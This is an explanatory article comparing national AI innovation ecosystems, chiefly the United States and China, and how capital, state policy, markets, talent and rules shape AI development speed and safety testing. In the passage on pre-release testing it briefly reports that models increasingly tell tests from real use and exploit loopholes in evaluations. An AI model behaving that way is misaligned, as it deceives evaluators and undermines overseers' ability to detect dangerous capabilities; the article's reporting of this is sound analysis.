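# How national innovation ecosystems shape the pace and safety practices of AI development

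## What a national innovation ecosystem is, and how pace and safety are measured

A national innovation ecosystem is the set of firms, investors, universities, state bodies, customers and rules in a country that together determine what gets invented and put to use. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because two countries, the United States and China, build most frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) and organise the work differently. People disagree about whether such national differences explain how fast AI advances or how carefully developers test what they build. Speed and care each cover several things. The concept of a national system began with a puzzle about exports.

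### Where the idea came from

In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List argued that a country trying to catch up with Britain needed an active state to build infrastructure and invest in what he called "mental capital". Lundvall's *Innovation System Research* traces the modern concept from List to the British economist Christopher Freeman, who used the phrase "national system of innovation" in a draft for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial countries. That draft, *Technological Infrastructure and International Competitiveness* (Freeman, 1982), addressed a pattern that trade theory explained poorly. During the 1960s and 1970s Japan and Germany gained export share while their relative prices and labour costs rose, and Britain lost share while its own seemed to fall, so price could not be the main explanation.

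Freeman's answer was technology and the institutions behind it. A firm with a new product has the export market to itself until imitators arrive, and by the time they have absorbed its technique, the leader has gone on to the next one. Staying ahead depended not only on research spending but also on education, government research and the ties between firms and their suppliers.

Freeman's 1987 book on Japan brought the term into the academic literature. Bengt-Åke Lundvall, of Aalborg University in Denmark, and the American economist Richard Nelson followed with edited volumes in 1992 and 1993. Their definitions, which the OECD's *National Innovation Systems* (1997) sets side by side, differ in emphasis. Freeman defined it as a "network of institutions in the public and private sectors" that together "initiate, import, modify and diffuse new technologies". Lundvall emphasized relationships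 within a nation's borders in the production and use of economically useful knowledge. Nelson focused on how well a country's own firms innovate.

All three claimed that innovation depends on links between institutions as well as on what any single firm does. Part of the evidence came from Sappho, a 1970s study at the University of Sussex. It compared the organisations behind pairs of similar innovations, one of which had succeeded and the other failed. Firms did better when their divisions communicated with one another and with suppliers and customers. The OECD later turned the idea into four flows that statisticians could try to count: collaboration among firms, collaboration between firms and public research, the spread of technology to firms that did not invent it, and the movement of skilled people.

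The change from "system" to "ecosystem" came out of business studies. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (Arenal, Armuña et al., 2025) credits the analogy to a 1993 article by Moore, who described companies from different industries competing, cooperating and changing together. Supporters of the newer word think the older models were too static. Critics doubt that it adds anything, and the two terms are nearly interchangeable for comparing countries on AI. Lewis (2021), writing about US national security, used "national innovation ecosystem" to mean a mix of research universities, flexible finance, competition and willingness to take risks.

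Lundvall had a different complaint, that policymakers had narrowed the concept to laboratories and research budgets and left out what people learn by making and using things. This omission matters for AI because, while a laboratory that trains a new model is doing science-based innovation, a factory that spends a year working out how to use one is also innovating, and counts of papers or patents don't measure that work.

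### Five parts, and what each might do

For AI, the ecosystem can usefully be divided into private capital, the state, the home market, talent and rules. The points below are possibilities rather than findings.

Private capital lets AI developers buy chips and hire staff long before a product earns anything, so it could speed up training. It includes venture capital, which is money invested in young firms for a share of ownership, in the expectation that a few large successes will pay for many failures. Private capital could make developers less cautious, because investors may press for an early launch, or more cautious, because a well-funded developer can afford to wait.

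The state can pay for research, supply computing power and buy the results, and it can require tests or approve systems without them. The draft report *China's AI Policies* (2026) contrasts a concentrated American industry with a Chinese one in which more actors share the work and the central government does more to coordinate them.

The home market is the customers, users and data a developer can reach within its own country's legal and language area. A large home market brings revenue and feedback sooner. Its effect on developers' caution probably depends on who uses the models, since a hospital or a bank has more to lose from a faulty model than someone trying a free chatbot.

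Talent limits how many serious developers a country can have and how many people can test a model competently. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that the United States still has by far the most AI researchers and developers, but that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. This drop in arrivals would take years to show up in the total.

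Rules can delay a release by adding steps before it. They can also help nervous customers know what to expect, in which case adoption might speed up even as launches slow down.

### Three kinds of pace

The measure of pace that gets the most attention is how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without that ability gained 6 points a year. It also found that, by this index, every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

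A lead of this sort differs from pace, since a country that stays seven months behind for three years has been improving about as fast as the leader. The size of the lead also depends on how it is measured. Lynch puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and describes the US lead as nearly gone. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third place in one global ranking in July to ninth by mid-September after a run of American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

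Release speed is the time between finishing a model and letting the public use it. It is hard for outsiders to measure because they can see when a model launched but often don't know when its training ended. Release speed also distorts comparisons of capability that date models by their release. If two developers finish equally good models on the same day, but one tests for a month and the other for four, the first will appear to be three months ahead.

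Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, follows a different pattern from frontier model development. Lynch reports that 28.3% of the US population uses generative AI, which ranks the country 24th in the world, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. Both of those countries are far behind the United States in building frontier models.

China is the clearest example of a country whose pace depends on what is measured. It trails on the best models, yet *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, from China Innovation Watch, reports that it accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Robot counts are a rough proxy for AI use, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed program and contain no AI model. A study by RAND, an American research institute, provides better evidence by comparing 1,181 AI developers in the two countries.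 *兰德报告揭示中美AI竞争新维度* (刘, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of that study, reports that 61% of the American firms sell only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese firms. The Chinese firms are more concentrated in robots, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy.

Some of this is deliberate. Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US Congress, said that Chinese policymakers are aiming to use AI across many industries and services rather than to build artificial general intelligence. A cheap model a few months behind the frontier may be good enough for that purpose. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, says that freely available models lower the cost of putting AI into factories and logistics. Who is ahead therefore depends on which kind of speed is being compared.

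### From the end of training to release

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce harm: testing before release, safeguards, outside review, publication of results, and delayed or limited release. Developers record much of this in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most safety measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

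The order of work varies between developers and the steps overlap, but a typical model goes through something like this:

1. The main training run ends. The model has absorbed an enormous amount of text and code, but it follows instructions badly.
2. Engineers refine it, a stage called post-training. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, so tests on an earlier version may understate what the finished model can do. A developer saves time by assuming that the early results still hold, and spends it by running the tests again.
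3. Staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Automated question sets are quick. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model take much longer, because someone has to recruit and supervise them.
4. The developer adds safeguards, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests and by filtering what goes in and out. Testers then try to get round them. Every success sends the engineers back to work, and this is where a schedule can slip by an unpredictable amount.
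5. Outsiders get access, if the developer allows it. How much they find depends on how long they have, and on whether they see the final version.
6. Managers compare the results with the safety framework and decide whether to release the model to everyone, release it to a limited group, or hold it back. Someone has to write the system card, preferably before the launch.
7. After release the developer watches how people use the model and corrects what it can.

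Bengio and colleagues describe how, in 2025, several companies could not rule out at the testing stage that their new models would give meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, but they could also have waited for better tests. The sequence of development stages does not determine that choice, so pressure from investors, rivals or governments could plausibly affect it.

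The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of care, because a developer with good automated tools may do in a week what takes another a month. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Outsiders mostly resort to counting what companies publish. Lynch reports that the average score on one such measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, dropped from 58 to 40 in a year. This drop shows less disclosure, not necessarily less testing, since a company could test thoroughly without publishing the results.

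### Open weights

The last step on the list works only for a model that stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can quickly tighten a filter, block an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, for anyone to download. Once other people have copies, the developer can't recall the model or enforce its safeguards. Users can switch off the filters or train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

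Developers often fine-tune such copies, which means training them further for a particular use. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models there were based on Chinese models. A flaw in one popular model can pass into thousands of models built from it, and no one can repair them all.

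Open release lets independent researchers examine a model directly and small firms use it cheaply. But the developer cannot reverse the decision, so safety depends heavily on the testing done beforehand. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on its index. If dangerous capabilities follow general ability, which they may not do exactly, a capability that one company keeps behind safeguards could be available for anyone to download about four months later.

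### Why causes are hard to establish

The Sappho study could compare innovations that were alike in most respects, but researchers cannot match countries that way. The United States and China differ in all five parts of the ecosystem and in much else, so if one of them builds better models or tests them more carefully, comparing the two cannot show which difference was responsible. Adding more countries is of limited help because few of them have a developer near the frontier. Where a country has only one or two such developers, it is hard to separate the effect of the national setting from the habits of a particular founder.

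The theory does not fill the gap. Lundvall defends the innovation system as a "focusing device" for organising case studies and comparisons, but accepts that it contains no general laws of cause and effect. According to Arenal and colleagues, one known weakness of ecosystem studies is that they struggle to show how the arrangement of institutions leads to more innovation.

National innovation ecosystems also influence one another. Freeman (1995), in *The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective*, conceded that international connections were growing but held that national schools, institutions and policies were still fundamental. That position is harder to defend for AI than for the chemical and machinery industries Freeman had studied earlier, because researchers change countries and open models are available to anyone with an internet connection. ABC News reports that the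 US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers part of its ability at much lower cost. To the extent that the accusation is right, the speed of Chinese progress is partly a product of American investment, not just of China's own ecosystem.

Some comparisons give better evidence of cause than a ranking of countries does. If two companies in the same country and under the same laws test their models very differently, the national setting cannot fully explain the difference. If a country changes one rule and its developers soon change their behaviour, while developers elsewhere do not, the rule may well be the cause. Even these comparisons rest on few cases, and a developer that sells worldwide may change its practice everywhere in response to one country's law, which would hide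 the law's effect in a comparison of countries.

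## Views on pace: private capital or state direction

Advocates of market-led development argue that AI progresses fastest where private investors can tolerate failure and developers can release models without asking permission. Advocates of state direction argue that governments speed up progress by funding work whose returns investors won't wait for and by pushing companies to use the results. Part of the disagreement is about which kind of pace matters, since the first group mostly has progress in the best models in mind, while the second is often thinking about adoption in places like factories and hospitals.

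### The market-led view

The argument is that nobody can tell in advance which research idea or company will produce the next big improvement, so a country does better by trying many than by choosing carefully among a few. DeepMind, a British laboratory founded in 2010, is a favourite example. It struggled to raise money from cautious European venture capitalists, according to *Europe's Innovation Lethargy Should Be a Lesson of What Not to Do*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's work now underpins Google's AI.

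ITIF thinks Europeans are reluctant to pay for the many failures that come with trying many ideas. American pension funds put 1.9% of their money into venture capital, while European ones put in 0.018%. In its view, Europe has the engineers and the universities but puts its savings into safer investments.

The market-led view also holds that approval before release takes time that a leading country can't spare. In June 2026, David Sacks, an entrepreneur and former White House "AI czar", estimated that the US led China by only six to nine months. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks feared losing this lead to an "FDA for AI", an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve drugs before they can be sold. A four-month approval would use up roughly half of such a lead. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs President Trump's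 AI task force, also argued in an interview with Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that detailed rules assume "a static set of knowledge" and that AI changes too fast for that. Approval may also deter new firms. ITIF says small start-ups can find the European Union's AI Act nearly impossible to navigate, whereas a large company can spread its legal costs over many products.

Much of the US government agrees. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing in July 2026. By September the president wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But the administration is not fully united. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott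 Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry about slowing developers down.

The argument about time is incomplete, because a constant delay before every release does not by itself slow improvement. Approval would slow it only if the wait deprived developers of revenue or feedback they needed for the next model, or discouraged people from founding firms. Both effects are plausible, but the second is very hard to measure because nobody can count the firms that were never started.

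### Why investors accept that most firms fail

A venture capital fund can do well even if nearly all its investments make no profit. Suppose a fund invests $1 million in each of 100 firms. Ninety fail and return nothing, nine return the original $1 million each, and one returns $200 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $209 million, a return of about 7.6% a year over ten years.

If a bank lent $1 million to each of the same firms and charged 10% interest over the life of the loan, the ten survivors would repay $11 million and the bank would lose $89 million. The bank earns only the interest however well a firm does, so it needs at least 91 of the 100 borrowers to repay to break even. It therefore has to avoid failures, while the venture fund's main risk is missing the winner. Without that one firm, the fund would have $9 million left.

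Market size might matter for the same reason. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of being a big winner, independently of the others. A fund that backs 20 firms has an 82% chance of finding no winner. With 100 firms the chance falls to 37%, and with 300 to 5%. In a market that is small or where investors are cautious, an investor who backs 20 firms and loses nearly everything may conclude that start-ups are a bad investment, when the problem was that they backed too few.

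The same arithmetic supports the strongest version of the complaint about regulation. If complying with a rule costs each firm $200,000, the fund must spend $120 million instead of $100 million, and it gets back 1.74 times its money rather than 2.09 times. Most of the extra $20 million goes to firms that would have failed anyway. Without that added cost, a two-year approval delay to the whole payout would lower the annual return from 7.6% to 6.3%. Only some funds would still invest on those terms.

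Employers and lenders, as well as investors, have to tolerate failure. An engineer can sensibly join a firm with a nine-in-ten chance of closing only if other employers will hire people from failed firms, and a founder needs to be able to borrow and try again. Apparent differences in national temperament may therefore partly reflect employment and bankruptcy law. European pension managers who avoid risk may likewise be following rules that favour safe assets.

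Spreading money across a portfolio suits young AI companies better than it suits training frontier models. There are few frontier developers, and each needs far more money than a fund could put into each of 100 companies. R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025), which argues for the freedom to innovate, attributes recent growth mainly to data centre spending by the largest US AI firms. These firms can pay for much of that spending from their existing businesses. Google's profits, for example, funded DeepMind after 2014. A country might therefore need rich technology companies as much as investors willing to take risks.

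### The state-led view

Chinese planners treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes how the recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan adopt the "AI+ Initiative", a policy of building AI into every sector. If most of the benefit comes from use, a government wastes time by waiting for companies to adopt AI at their own speed.

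Defenders of a large state role, in China and elsewhere, also say that governments can wait longer than private investors for a return. Basic research may take decades to pay off, and the firm that funds it often can't keep the benefit to itself, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. In *AI innovation*, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) write that deep learning and reinforcement learning, the techniques behind today's models, came out of academic laboratories with federal funding in the United States. Private investors came in after the techniques had proved to work.

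Infrastructure raises a similar problem. A network of data centres can serve thousands of firms and universities, but no single user has reason to build it for the rest. Kong and Li list China Computing Net, a national computing network, and "East Data, West Computing", a strategy for sending computing work from China's crowded east to data centres in the west. Ding (2022), in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, distinguishes this support for a general technology from the more familiar Chinese practice of backing particular industries. American universities lack enough support of this kind. According to a Stanford report quoted by DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan, academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands. A task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a shared national resource, but the resource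 gets about $30 million a year.

The state can then push AI into ordinary industry. A manufacturer that tries AI first pays for its mistakes, while competitors learn from them for free, so each has a reason to wait. Official targets, subsidies and purchases by state-owned firms can overcome this reluctance. At Davos in January 2026, the Chinese professor Gong Ke said the national plan targets 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* compares the ambition to turning AI into a utility like water or electricity. It is unclear what these targets measure. Digital Watch applies the 70% to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, while deBlanc-Knowles and Pan describe it as AI penetration across the economy, and a chatbot on a company's website might count towards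 either.

Critics doubt that officials can choose well. An opening speaker at a US Senate commerce committee hearing (transcribed in Rev's *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy*) warned that industrial policies that might have worked for electric vehicles and solar panels would not necessarily win in AI. Those industries had a known product to make cheaper, but it is much less clear what the best AI system of 2030 will look like. Overproduction is another danger. Harvard D3's review of research on China's approach mentions fiscal strain from industrial overinvestment and the risk that AI adds capacity to an economy with weak domestic demand.

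Eesley, in *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'*, thinks advocates of private capital and of state direction both overlook the institutions between laboratory and market. Josh Lerner's 2009 book found that most government attempts to engineer innovation disappoint, while Mariana Mazzucato's, from 2011, showed that public money was central to the internet and biotechnology. Eesley thinks these institutions reconcile the two findings. Stanford put an industrial park next to its researchers in 1951 and founded a technology licensing office in 1970. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute launched the chipmaker TSMC in 1987. On this account, public money that would produce an industry with the help of such institutions produces only academic papers without them. Eesley's cases are successes, so they can't show how often similar institutions achieved nothing.

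### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees with Chinese planners that what matters is putting AI to use across industry, but he doubts that China is good at it. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding, 2024) draws on the history of industrial revolutions. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States grew faster than Britain or Germany because Americans were better at using machine tools in almost every branch of industry, which let factories make interchangeable parts. The faster growth did not come from dominating the major inventions in chemicals and electricity.

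Ding expects AI to follow the same course because general-purpose technologies share three traits. They keep improving, they have uses in many industries, and they deliver their full benefits only after users change how they work. Electricity, for example, raised productivity once manufacturers reorganised their factories around it. Such changes take a long time, and being first to invent the technology does little to shorten them. In an early 2026 interview reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding described a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

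Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for a country that is good at inventing but bad at spreading what it invents. In a paper that ChinaTalk quotes, Ding argues that a rising power with this deficit is less likely to keep rising than one would expect from its inventions. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission that by this standard China was "far from being a science and technology superpower".

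The evidence in the 2024 essay comes mostly from older technologies. Cloud computing adoption among American firms averaged over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate, and most firms will use AI through the cloud. By 2020, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using data-based prediction. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and its companies and universities published far less AI research together. The state caused some of these problems. Internet censorship and rules that keep data inside the country cut small businesses off from foreign cloud services, and strict controls on political content are hard to apply to a model that will write about anything.

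Some of this is now out of date, and any US advantage in diffusion is not yet visible in manufacturing. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but deBlanc-Knowles and Pan report that Chinese factories now use five times as many robots as American ones. They also find that AI use in the United States varies widely by sector, at 38% in information, 13% in manufacturing and 8% in transport.

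Evidence on chatbots and other AI applications is mixed. Some months before China approved its new five-year plan in 2026, The Wire China reported that leading Chinese models had fewer regular users than American ones, although over 90% of the Chinese population is online. By mid-2026, technology executives and investors interviewed for Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* were saying that China was better at getting AI to everyday users. This is weaker evidence against Ding's argument than it may seem, because Ding had already acknowledged in the 2024 essay that China does well with consumer products such as mobile payments, and the essay's doubts were about businesses. Better data on how Chinese firms use AI would do more to settle the question than more data on app users.

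Ding's argument concerns long-run economic growth, so it does not contradict the market-led view of frontier models. But it weakens the assumption that a lead of six or nine months decides which country benefits. It also offers only limited support for state planning, because adoption depends heavily on large numbers of ordinary engineers, and planners cannot train them just by setting a target.

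### Varieties of capitalism

In 2001 Peter Hall and David Soskice proposed a theory of why different countries might be good at different kinds of innovation. They divided rich democracies into two groups. In liberal market economies, such as the United States, firms deal with workers, investors and each other mainly through markets. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany, firms rely more on long-term relationships, business associations and agreements with employees.

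Hall and Soskice argued that liberal economies favour radical innovation, meaning entirely new products or major changes in how firms make things. A company there can hire specialists for a risky project and dismiss them if it fails, buy another firm to get its technology, or raise venture capital. Coordinated economies favour steady improvement of existing products. Workers with secure jobs can suggest a better process without fearing that they will lose those jobs, and patient lenders give a firm time to perfect what it makes. Hall and Soskice therefore expected each country to specialise in the kind of innovation its institutions support. Patent data across 30 fields of technology seemed to support this, with Germany's strengths almost the opposite of America's.

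The main criticism is that the evidence for the prediction depends heavily on including one outlier, the United States. Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the prediction across more countries and found that the data did not support it. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, tested it again and found that the pattern held in some industries but not as a general rule. *Comparative institutional advantage* (2018) describes itself as an obituary for this part of the theory.

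American firms build most frontier AI models, and observers could easily give liberal markets too much credit for this. Britain, Canada and Australia are also liberal market economies, but none has a domestically owned developer to match the American leaders. Something more particular to the United States, perhaps its size or its existing technology companies, may explain more than its type of capitalism does. The varieties of capitalism theory, which the term "liberal market economy" comes from, does not cover China.

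Hall and Soskice were explaining specialisation, not overall speed. Their theory implies that German firms should be relatively good at the slow work of fitting AI into machine tools, even if they never train a frontier model. Ding's history suggests that this skill could be very valuable.

### Private firms in China, public money in America

The labels "market-led" and "state-led" fit the two largest ecosystems less well than politicians in either country imply. Since 2023, developers in China have had to file public-facing generative AI models with regulators before launch, and the resulting registry shows who makes them. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found that private companies dominated both model development and deployment throughout that period. State-owned firms played a smaller part, with three models from China Mobile,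 five from China Telecom and seven from the technology group Inspur. Universities and public bodies mostly built specialised tools, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants and state-controlled banks seven customer service assistants, which are small numbers given the government's aim of widespread AI adoption.

The registry leaves out military research and systems that companies use internally, and it counts a whole family of models, such as DeepSeek's, as one entry however often the developer updates it. It also records who filed a model but not who paid for it, so a private firm listed there may have taken money from a guidance fund, an investment fund set up with public money. Qian found that local governments also reward filing directly. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward from 2 million yuan to 5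 million between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for certain large models. Five provinces account for over 80% of the models, but some of those filings may reflect where the subsidies are rather than where the inventive work happens.

Even so, the records don't fit well with a single national plan. Cities compete for companies, which also compete with one another. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. The state's role has also changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of state planning and heavy investment with minimal regulation, so a government can direct an industry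 without restricting it much.

American officials want more from the state than their speeches against regulation suggest. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, Kratsios (2025) asked for prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it, as well as "pro-innovation" rules. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) told Congress that the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine federal data and supercomputers with AI, was the largest federal scientific effort since Apollo. ITIF warns about European regulation, but it also asks Washington to expand public research funding and praises China's public investment funds.

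The US government is also a customer. In a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, discussed the use of companies' models on classified military work. Officials were also working out how to use Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet released to the public, to protect government systems. No licence is required, but the Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews. According to Curi's sources, these have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

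The US government also affects how fast other countries develop AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists export controls and investment screening among the tools for protecting the American lead. US controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and the Asia Society found that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad. People in the industry estimate that Huawei's alternatives are about two generations behind. Part of the gap between the two countries may therefore come from American state power rather than from private capital working better.

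Other countries combine these factors differently. The Gulf states have public capital and light rules, a combination neither camp discusses much. Britain has light rules and an active venture market, but its best-known AI laboratory was sold to a foreign buyer. Comparing these countries makes it possible to consider capital, the state, the home market and rules separately.

| Ecosystem | Capital | State role | Home market | Rules |
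|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deep venture capital market; large technology firms also spend their own profits | Funds research, buys models and controls chip exports | Large and rich; AI use varies widely by industry | No federal licence; voluntary reviews before release; state laws differ |
| China | Mostly private developers, with public funds and local subsidies alongside | Sets adoption targets and builds computing networks | Very large and online; strong in consumer apps | Developers file public-facing models before launch; political censorship |
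| European Union | Shallower venture market; pension funds take little part | Funds research; member states also run their own industrial policies | Large and rich, but split by language and national law | AI Act, with duties that increase with risk |
| United Kingdom | Active venture market; foreign buyers may acquire promising firms | Funds research and a public institute that tests models | Medium-sized; English eases sales abroad | No general AI law; existing regulators cover their own fields |
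| South Korea | Large business groups carry much of the investment | Supports domestic models and computing capacity | Medium-sized, with its own language | General AI law in force since January 2026 |
| Gulf states | Sovereign wealth funds and state-linked companies | Owner, investor and customer at once | Small; very high use in the United Arab Emirates | Few AI-specific limits on release |

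## Views on safety: what rivalry does to caution

People who agree that rivalry speeds up AI development often disagree about what it does to safety. Some think competition weakens caution in every country, so companies and governments need common rules. Others think a developer can be cautious only when it is well ahead of less careful rivals, so a country should get ahead first. A more optimistic view is that rivalry can raise standards because customers, courts and reputation reward safe products. Much of the formal work builds on a 2013 model in which teams gain speed by skimping on safety.

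### The case for common rules

Suppose two companies each want three more months to test a model. Each fears that the other will release first and take its customers, so both release early, though both would prefer that everyone wait. Economists call this a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies face one. They believed that many companies would like to keep risks closer to the level that is best for society, but that competition makes this expensive.

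"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make joint caution more likely: developers trust one another, they all gain a lot when everyone is careful, they all lose a lot when nobody is, a company loses little by being careful alone, and it gains little by cheating. A law can change these incentives directly, since a fine takes away the gain from cheating and a compulsory test protects the companies that would have tested anyway. Industry standards might have some of the same effects. In a post about the paper, OpenAI described cooperation as taking appropriate safety precautions while still competing.

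The problem is harder between countries because no court can fine both sides. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an American push for artificial general intelligence risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. The worst outcome they describe is humans losing control of AI altogether, but they also warn that China might win anyway or that the race might start a war. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push could prompt China to start.

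Many specialists share the worry about racing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to release AI systems and rush out unsafe ones, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so a very bad software failure might qualify without killing anyone. These figures measure expert opinion and can't show how much competition changes testing.

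### The case for getting ahead first

If one careful developer stops, a less careful one may carry on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. People who want their country to get ahead add that a lead gives a developer time for caution. A developer that is seven months ahead can use four of them for extra testing and still release first. Askell and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, noting that in a race with no finish line, the front-runner has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed as its lead grows.

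Some politicians go further and conclude that a country should drop the rules that slow it down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Vice President JD Vance, for example, warned at a 2025 summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". That year the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though it did not become law.

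Abiri doesn't dispute that countries are competing, but argues that deregulation would make the winner safer only if its lead lasts, the rules really slow innovation, and the country ends up more secure overall.

On the first condition, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage. The evidence is less clear than this suggests, because the gap in test scores can shrink while the lead in months stays about the same. A steady lead of about seven months, the average Epoch AI found, could leave time for the same testing period before every release.

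Abiri also doubts that rules slow innovation much. Companies report that well-designed governance streamlines their work, and clear rules spare them the paralysis of uncertain liability. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, and cites a research review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with cars is limited, because emissions rules created demand for a product that companies could sell, while testing whether an AI model helps with biological weapons creates no such product.

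The security argument is the strongest of the three because it holds no matter who wins. A model that helps people make weapons endangers the country that built it as well as its rivals. Abiri expects deregulation to remove checks on cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. Later it would weaken safeguards against biological weapons, such as the screening of DNA orders, and in the long run it would encourage countries to deploy systems they can't control.

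All this counts against deregulating to get ahead, but not against seeking a lead through better chips or more researchers while keeping safety rules. A government that does the latter still has to keep its lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, objects that perfect security is impossible and that the safety buffer people cite to justify speed would not exist.

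### The case that safety sells

In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too*, Amanda Askell asked why, if competition makes AI companies cut corners, the same thing doesn't happen more often in other private markets. The usual answer is that unsafe products lose money. Customers who can tell how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. A serious failure also damages the company's reputation, brings lawsuits and may lead to stricter regulation. A company that expects to be in business for decades therefore has reason to invest in safety, and a company with a safer product can take customers from its rivals.

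*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may discover that a developer has ignored safety and then refuse its product. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, it takes 60% of the market against one careful rival instead of 50%. That gain in sales disappears once customers have more than a one-in-six chance of finding out. The careless developer also saves money on precautions, so deterring it requires a higher chance of discovery. If precautions are cheap, fairly modest scrutiny could be enough, at least in a market where developers earn money from ordinary sales.

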